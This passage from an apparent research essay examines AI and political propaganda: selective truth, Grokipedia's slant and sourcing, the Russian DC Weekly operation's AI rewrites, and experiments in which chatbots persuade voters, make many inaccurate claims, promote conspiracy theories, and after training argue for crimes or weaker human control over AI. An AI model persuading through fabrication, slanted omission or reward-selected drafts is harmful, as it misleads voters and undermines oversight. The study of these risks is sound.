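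After a full report, the odds that the policy works are 2^(4 − 6), or one to four, so she is 20% confident that it does. If a speaker tells her only the four favourable facts and she assumes there are no others, the odds are sixteen to one and she is 94% confident. Every statement she heard was true, and she reasoned correctly from them.

A more suspicious reader knows that there are ten facts and that the speaker chose which to report. She reasons that he would have reported any other favourable fact, so the six he left out must all be unfavourable. She therefore returns to odds of one to four, or 20%, although nobody has told her what the six facts are.

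The economist Paul Milgrom worked out the general version of this argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a seller knows the quality of a product and may withhold information about it but may not lie. Buyers therefore assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, so a seller with anything better to report gains by reporting it. In equilibrium, the seller discloses everything. If propaganda worked this way, selecting facts would have little point, and a rule against lying would be enough to protect the public.

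It fails for most political readers, because they don't meet its conditions. A reader has to know how many relevant facts exist. If she thinks there are only six, she allows for two unfavourable ones and stays at 80%, but if she thinks there are eight, she ends at 50%. Hardly anyone knows how many facts bear on a tax reform, and there may be no definite number.

She also has to know that the speaker has the facts. Suppose she thinks there was only an even chance that he had come across any given one. For a factor of two, a fact turns out favourable with a probability of two-thirds if the policy works and one-third if it doesn't. Silence about one fact then multiplies the odds by

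(1 − ½ × ⅔) / (1 − ½ × ⅓) = 0.8,

whereas it would multiply them by 0.5 if she were sure that he knew. Six such silences reduce the odds from sixteen to one to about four to one, and she is still 81% confident in a policy that the full record counts against. The excuse of ignorance is a valuable one for a propagandist.

Finally, the reader has to know that the speaker has an interest and which side it favors. Buyers know that a car dealer wants to sell the car. A chatbot's system prompt is usually hidden, and if users believe that a model has no political stake, as premise 1 holds, they have no reason to be suspicious of what it leaves out, which makes selective truth more effective. Suspecting every speaker would not be much better, because a reader who always assumes the worst will misjudge an honest speaker who knew only four facts.

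### Sources and wording in AI systems

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, suggests how a model can slant an account without changing the facts. Grok writes the articles, and Musk presents the site as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which is true. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a language classifier to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supported conservatives. The probability was almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

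A comparison of 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia found that for nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, this was true only about half the time. The difference seems to arise because Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' own leanings. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, an article's conservative lean rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own conservatism on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles leaned further right for the most conservative politicians and further left for the most liberal ones, roughly as if each politician's supporters had written them.

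Grokipedia did not clearly favor Republicans more in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, but the test included only 27 such Republicans and could have missed a small effect. The classifier also can't fully distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's views at length. This evidence suggests that Grokipedia's wording is slanted, but not in the way an owner would order to help his candidates.

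Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found something closer to favouritism. They had four models rate the neutrality of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia tended to flatter politicians from economically right-wing parties and to be harder on politicians from parties that favour equality for gay people. Wikipedia treated those politicians more kindly. All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which rated it slightly less neutral. However, the models' ratings varied widely (Claude rated 25% of articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87%), and nobody checked them against human judgments.

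The results probably differ because one study measured whose side the author seemed to be on while the other measured how favourably the article treated its subject, and because American politicians are not typical of politicians worldwide. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the two sites organise their accounts of events in much the same way. The sites differed mainly in their evaluative language, and in which pages Grokipedia included and how heavily it rewrote them.

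An encyclopedia can also be selective about its sources. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that Grokipedia and Wikipedia shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, but that Grokipedia relied more on sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among millions of citations. The difference is larger on controversial subjects, where nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles used a source that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's, according to figures from Mantzarlis that DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources, which makes them more likely to include a bad one, but that can't account for a gap this large. A defender of Grokipedia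 would object that Wikipedia's editors are not impartial judges of reliability, though that objection is hard to apply to Stormfront.

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, has a search tool with a much simpler slant. Renée DiResta, a researcher formerly at the Stanford Internet Observatory, spent a few hours asking it questions soon after its launch. Apart from one article in Time, it cited only right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and The Epoch Times. The tool runs on technology from Perplexity. In Renault and colleagues' study, Democrats sent Perplexity's own service more fact-checking requests than Republicans did. The difference between the two services seems to lie in the list of outlets. If so, the operator didn't need to retrain the model or ask it to say anything false.

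The clearest case of deliberate propaganda is DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until September, the site mostly copied articles from partisan outlets word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The rewritten stories kept the facts, people and quotations of the originals but had a new slant. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a statement that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

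The site also spread more than a dozen invented stories, including a claim, repeated by tens of thousands of people on social media, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. A model that refused to invent the yacht story could still have written nearly everything else on the site, and those other articles made the story more believable.

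After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period and covered a wider range of topics, although the researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. They also had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets made readers agree more with the article's main point, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The earlier articles were copied from experienced partisan outlets, so a model that is now several generations old roughly matched human propagandists at slanting the news.

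People who use AI in politics may not want fakes, even where AI could easily produce them. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with the same title as Wack and colleagues' paper, found that Indian influencers, consultants and advertisers mostly sought to persuade rather than deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

### Whether follow-up questions help

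Defenders of the view that AI resists lying can reply that selective truth is a much weaker tool than lying, because it can go only as far as the facts allow. When DiResta asked Truth Social's tool whether someone had stolen the 2020 election from Trump, it answered no, because even the Fox articles it relied on reported that no one had. An opponent can also supply the missing facts, and anyone who then sees all ten will return to 20%. And people can question a chatbot, unlike a leaflet or a headline, so a voter who is told about rising passenger numbers can ask what the tram line cost.

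This is a good reply, and the election answer shows that it sometimes works in practice. If a system never lies, a user who asks directly about a fact will get either the truth or a refusal. In the example of the ten facts, each of the six missing facts that she brings up halves the odds. Her confidence falls from 94% to 89%, 80% and 67% after the first three, and a fourth brings it to 50%. But she has to know what to ask about, and she most needs the facts she has never heard of.

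She could instead ask what speaks against the policy. The system that chose the four favourable facts would also choose which objections to give her, and an operator who can order selection in the first answer can usually order it in this one too. If the system gives her two of the six objections, she is at 80% and will probably stop asking, since she believes she has heard both sides. If she asks whether there is anything else, "no" would be a lie, but the system could say "Those are the main objections", which is a judgment that nobody can disprove. So a follow-up question helps a lot if the system tries to leave people with an accurate picture, and much less if it only avoids false statements.

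A refusal can also be informative. When DeepSeek's R1 declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square, anyone who knew about China's rules could guess why. But chatbots refuse requests for many reasons, including caution about politics in general, so users can't learn much from most refusals. A tool like Truth Social's may omit a fact without refusing anything. If none of the outlets it searches has reported the fact, the tool can answer every question as honestly as possible and still leave it out.

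Asking a second system gets around this if that system has a different owner and different sources. A suspicious user can easily do this in a country where several chatbots are available. It works less well when both systems lack the same information, and premise 2 suggests that they often will, because models that learn from the same record will miss what it leaves out. Systems can also draw on each other's output. Koch and Posztos cite an estimate that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so a user who turns to another chatbot may get Grok's wording again.

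Many readers can't question the model because they see only the finished text, as readers of DC Weekly did. A few of its articles contained the model's stray notes, but most gave no sign that a model had written them or what its instructions were.

Grokipedia lets readers submit missing facts and corrections, but Grok itself is supposed to review them. DiResta found that her entry wrongly accused her team of censoring 22 million tweets, and the correction took about two weeks. According to ThePrint, most suggestions once got a decision within minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the decisions stopped in late April 2026. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that by August, 13,002 suggestions had received no answer, though the form was still accepting more.

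## How models are steered toward persuasion, and what it costs in accuracy

The second main counterargument is that persuasion is a skill, which a model can use for any side, whatever its own leanings. An operator can prompt a model to persuade and can also train it to be more persuasive. Kowal and colleagues showed that most models will argue for a political claim when told to, but they used a simulated user and recorded only whether the model tried to persuade. Other researchers have measured how far models move real people's opinions and how many of the models' claims are true.

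### An experiment on 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in Science as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 models argue about 707 political issues. Each participant rated statements about one issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model instructed to persuade them of a position fixed in advance, and then rated the statements again. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

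Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across the study's conditions, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Either average could result from a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people.

Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These results somewhat weaken Ellul's objection that short experiments reveal nothing about propaganda, though rating a statement is still very different from acting on it.

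### Size, instructions and personal details

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to pretrain a model added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so a hundredfold increase should add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by more than that, 3.5 points. The researchers assume that the two versions were the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later post-training. There is no sign that this post-training was aimed at persuasion.

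The prompt, which any customer could change, also affected how persuasive models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points, a larger gain than a tenfold increase in computing power produced. Other strategies, such as storytelling, helped less. Two strategies, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing, did worse than having no strategy.

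Personal details made little difference to how persuasive the models were. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments added facts such as age, education and party. Personalising added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. On this evidence, an operator loses little persuasive power by working without personal data. One reason may be that a chatbot already responds to whatever the person types, so a profile adds less.

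### Picking the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to persuade. They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, but this increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, and the true effect may be zero.

A reward model worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the participant's opinion would move. Whenever a participant sent a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

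A simplified formula shows what the method depends on. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the reward model's estimates correlate with the true effects at r. Choosing the best of k drafts then gains, on average,

gain = r × s × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected highest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 drafts to 20 improves the gain by only 15%. If the drafts are all much alike, s is close to zero and even a perfect judge has nothing to choose between.

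The reward model added 2.32 points to the effect of models with public parameters. The effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had finished training for their own products gained only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that such models write more uniform drafts, which means a small s in the formula.

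In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge commercial ones. But while the small model wrote the replies, a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants chose among them. A government or a large political party could afford to train a model this way, but someone with only a laptop and a downloaded model would find it harder.

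Picking among drafts with a reward model also avoids emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues' models began to misbehave after further training on bad code, but this method does not change the persuading model's parameters. An operator can return to the ordinary model by no longer using the reward model. If premise 3 is right that forcing a false picture on a model damages it, there is no obvious way for this kind of steering to cause that damage.

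### More claims, more errors

The most persuasive conversations were full of information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

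They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that GPT-4o had extracted from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 came from the older GPT-4o, so the accuracy ratings for other models' claims are less certain.

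Most of what people read was therefore roughly accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. Asking the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, although the prompt asked for facts of high quality. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Changes in training show a similar pattern:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
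|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be the most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. These averages imply roughly 6.6 inaccurate and 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 and 4.7 in the study as a whole.

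An inaccurate claim is not necessarily a lie in Ren and colleagues' sense, and the experiment didn't compare the claims with the models' neutral answers. Much of the output may be closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit, since the reward model chose replies only for their predicted effect on the reader. The errors also aren't the lasting damage that premise 3 predicts. When a prompt causes them, the operator can presumably remove most of them by changing the prompt.

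### Whether the errors do the persuading

Falsehoods might persuade better than truths, because a speaker who can invent evidence can make up whatever would convince the listener. Alternatively, the number of claims might be what persuades people, and a model pushed to make many claims might make errors because it runs out of accurate ones. In the first case, keeping the model honest would always make it less persuasive. In the second, an operator could check the claims and remove the false ones with little loss of persuasiveness, provided that enough true ones remained.

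Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than under the standard information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment barely tested what happens when a model fabricates a lot. A more helpful comparison, across all the conditions, found that those with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models trained to imitate persuasive conversations also became more accurate without becoming noticeably less persuasive.

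So the false claims were probably a by-product of steering the models toward persuasion. That is only partly reassuring, because readers still received them, and an operator who cares only about persuasion has no reason to pay for fact-checking.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to shift than a choice between two candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Participants talked for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one side. The models shifted people's preferences and voting intentions more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

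Policy arguments that drew on facts and evidence worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. But Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai think that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know".

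This gives some support to much weaker versions of Krugman's premises 2 and 3. If the training text offers less accurate material for one side, a model arguing for that side has to stretch the truth further. Alternatively, one side's candidates may have made more false claims for the model to repeat, or the sources behind the accuracy ratings may lean to the left. Whatever the cause, the model argued for the candidate without refusing or becoming deranged, but it got more things wrong, which a campaign might accept.

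### Seven newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the two 2025 studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Those models have since been replaced too. The issues were a $15 hourly minimum wage in the United States and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Chen and colleagues counted how many more people took the chatbot's side afterwards, so their figures can't be compared with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

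On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The researchers adjusted a result from an earlier experiment to get that estimate, because a technical fault had blanked out the minimum wage video. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, since a seven-turn conversation gets more of a person's attention than a short advert does. The chatbots always argued the assigned side in the first experiment, and Chen and colleagues note a single exception in the second, in which Claude discussed both sides.

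In the second experiment, every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. All four models won people over in both directions, but they won more people over to the liberal position than to the conservative one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 26.2 points for the liberal side and 11.8 for the conservative side. Even Grok 4, whose owner sides with Republicans, gained 16.9 and 7.9. The models may argue better for positions they lean towards, but the two groups of participants also differed, and one may have been easier to persuade. If the models did have a leaning, it did not stop them from persuading people towards the other side.

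The results for prompts were less tidy than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The gains in the second experiment, in points, were:

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 points. But the information prompt also hurt GPT-4.1's performance in the first experiment, so the drop for GPT-5 is probably real. Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much people changed their views, whereas urging them to take an action such as signing a petition was associated with larger changes. The causation in that second result may be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition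 to someone who already seems to agree. An operator evidently can't assume that one prompt will work for every model, and would have to test prompts on real people or a good substitute for them.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all of them had the information prompt. On ten British policy issues, the shifts relative to a chat about something non-political were:

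| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Many returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect reached 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points larger.

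The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore probably came from presenting far more material in the same time, not from arguing more subtly than a world champion.

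This experiment also adds to the evidence on falsehood. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In a simple model of this pattern, with T true claims and F false ones,

persuasion = b × (T + F),

where b is the effect of one claim. An operator with plenty of true material gains nothing from inventing more if the conversation is already full. One who has six true points and room for thirty gains a great deal, because invented claims can fill the rest. An assertive model that is careless with facts would therefore be most valuable to the side with the weakest case. The formula ignores the chance that an opponent exposes the inventions, and these participants heard from no opponent.

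Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A persuasive model can therefore be accurate, and a developer who wants both qualities can probably have them.

Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a British fundraising firm. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, compared with people who had chatted about something else. The sums are small, but they partly address Ellul's complaint that a survey answer doesn't predict what a person will do.

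In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, and the true effect could be zero. Neither had any detectable effect on a new choice about donating. These figures suggest that a single conversation is rather unlikely to win an election. A propagandist would have to keep people talking for months, and many people outside a paid study would not talk for even 15 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

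### Competition for an audience

The operators discussed so far asked models to persuade, but mostly didn't ask them to say false things. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models are trained only to win over an audience. It used two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For the election task, a model drafted two statements from a real candidate's biography. A small OpenAI model then played twenty voters with different personal histories, who chose between the two statements. Training made the writing model more likely to produce the kind of statement that won.

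The trained models beat their untrained versions in 52% to 55% of the simulated votes. Their statements also became less truthful, although their instructions were to stay truthful. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found disinformation in 5.7% of one model's statements before training and in about 7% afterwards. For the other model, the share rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The figure in the paper's abstract, "22.3% more disinformation", sounds more dramatic because it is a relative increase. The abstract pairs it with a 4.9% gain in votes, which comes from a different model.

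Training also changed the model's rhetoric. Before training, the model vaguely described one candidate as a defender of the Constitution. Afterward, it described him as defending the Constitution against an assault by the "radical progressive left". A fact-checker would struggle to verify or refute either description, which makes this change a better example of propaganda than a wrong figure would be.

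Training did not always have these side effects. One model's social media posts contained almost three times as much disinformation after training, but disinformation in the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even as its posts won more approval. Simulated voters may also reward things that real ones don't. El and Zou checked only the sales task with real people, who preferred the trained model's descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The experiment is best read as showing that training for popularity can produce some falsehoods that nobody asked for. If careless invention counts as lying, this is evidence against the weak version of the claim about resistance, which holds that models don't lie systematically unless somebody sets out to make them.

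### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training a model to persuade can also make it persuade when its operator hasn't asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adapted Kowal and colleagues' test by removing the instruction to persuade. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the researchers recorded whether the model argued for it. They then trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing every deliberately deceptive argument.

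After this training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%. It argued for weakening human control over AI in 33% of cases, up from 25%, and for committing serious crimes in 4%, up from zero. Training on replies written in an evil character raised the figure for serious crimes from zero to 82%. Shifting the model's internal activity towards such a character while it was running, without training, made no consistent difference.

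This result comes from one small model, and the test counted attempts to persuade, so nobody knows whether the model would have convinced anyone. If larger models behave the same way, a propagandist who trains a model to argue for his claims may find that it also argues for other people's conspiracy theories in front of his voters. Using a reward model to choose among drafts doesn't involve this training, so it may avoid the problem.

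Ordinary chatbots already use persuasive techniques in almost every reply, according to Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about politics, marketing, mental health and explanations of everyday things. Of 7,657 replies, all but three contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 comments by people on the same threads. But the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. If giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, this measure treats ordinary explanations as persuasion. Chatbots also write long replies, which have more room for persuasive techniques.

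The result is still useful for detecting propaganda. Persuasive techniques are everywhere, so a tester has to look for slant rather than for those techniques.

### Advocacy for an assigned side

Defenders of AI could object that none of these experiments shows propaganda, because each model argued for the side it was given, as a barrister or debater does. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* begins from the point that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. People don't usually think canvassers do anything wrong by changing minds on the doorstep, and a small charity that can't afford canvassers might do a lot of good with a chatbot.

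The objection is correct about the experiments, which don't meet the working definition of propaganda. The researchers had no political goal of their own, and most participants had only one or a few conversations. The participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

It is less convincing about what the models could do elsewhere. A ministry that wants to defend its record needs the same skill as a debating society, and could use the same model with much the same prompt. The ministry would supply the missing parts itself, by choosing the goal, repeating the message for months and perhaps hiding its source. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

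Ordinary advocacy also has protections that a private chat lacks. A barrister faces an opponent who has read the same case documents, and she can be punished for misleading the court. Argyle adds that the democratic ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter alone with a persuasive chatbot hears only one. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied, nearly three in ten claims were inaccurate.

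If every party had the same model, each would again face an opponent, but the company supplying the model would still have a good deal of power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that such a company could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Suppose a model argues vigorously for lower taxes but offers a balanced summary when asked to support higher ones. The first reply would pass as ordinary advocacy and the second as ordinary caution, so only someone who had made both requests would see the slant.

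## Whether audiences reward truth over falsehood

Defenders of premise 4 would expect a company that tilted its model in this way to lose customers, because users and buyers want accurate answers. The premise combines the claim that true arguments persuade people better than false ones, so a lying model persuades fewer people, with the claim that people turn away from a source they think is biased. Either claim could hold without the other, since people might judge an argument by whether they trust or like the chatbot rather than by the argument's quality.

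### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that AI conversations favour the truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which found that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But the chatbot was arguing against the theories, and the facts supported its case. The result therefore could not show whether people were persuaded by the facts or by the chatbot's skill at arguing, which could also have persuaded them of the opposite.

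All three researchers then joined a team that tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The team's paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), was first released in January as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

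The table shows how far belief moved, in points, and what share of the chatbot's claims for the theory were false:

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
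| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief in a theory about as effectively as it lowered it, and chance could easily explain the small differences. The standard version's safeguards hardly mattered, because it still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models (all since superseded), Gemini and Grok made false claims about twice as often as Claude but were no better at promoting the theories. Three models are too few to prove anything, but this result fits the earlier evidence that the number of claims affects persuasion more than their accuracy does.

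OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently, promoting a theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This is encouraging evidence about how OpenAI trained the model, but it doesn't show whether audiences prefer truth to lies, because the participants heard very few lies.

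Participants didn't seem to hold the lies against the chatbot. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against it did, and said they had learned more new information. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group. Both groups rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased. It may have been more pleasant to talk to when it agreed with something people already half believed. When all four experiments are pooled, however, the chatbot that argued against the theories received higher ratings, so it would be too strong to say that people preferred the chatbot that lied. Still, trust rose in the first experiment, whereas premise 4 would lead one to expect it to fall after a misleading conversation.

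Very large changes of mind were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since people started at 55 on average and so had slightly more room to fall than to rise. Still, the chatbot seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to give one up almost completely.

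### A model that may use only true claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It argued against the theories about as well as before, but when it argued for them, belief rose by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others it did promote the theory, but less effectively. If x is the average rise in the conversations where it complied, then roughly

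0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes x about 7.8. The standard model had managed 11.9, so a model that was willing to promote the theory but could use only true claims kept about two-thirds of its effect. The researchers' own estimate, which compares only conversations in which the model complied, is 64%.

Falsehood therefore helps a propagandist somewhat, but it isn't necessary. In the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points when standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, almost the same as its overall average. The chatbot could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, much like the headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination. An instruction to be truthful also protects people only if the operator is willing to give it.

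### Correction and sharing

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then read that the first chatbot might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

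In the fourth experiment, correction undid the misleading persuasion but left the accurate kind in place, which is an advantage for truth. People who had heard the case against a theory also got a correction of any false claims in that case, and they remained persuaded. This counts against the idea that people just believe whichever chatbot they talked to last.

The conditions for correction were nearly ideal, though. The correction came within minutes, and the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. A voter who gets a slanted answer from an assistant usually won't get an admission or a list of the errors, and may never see a correction.

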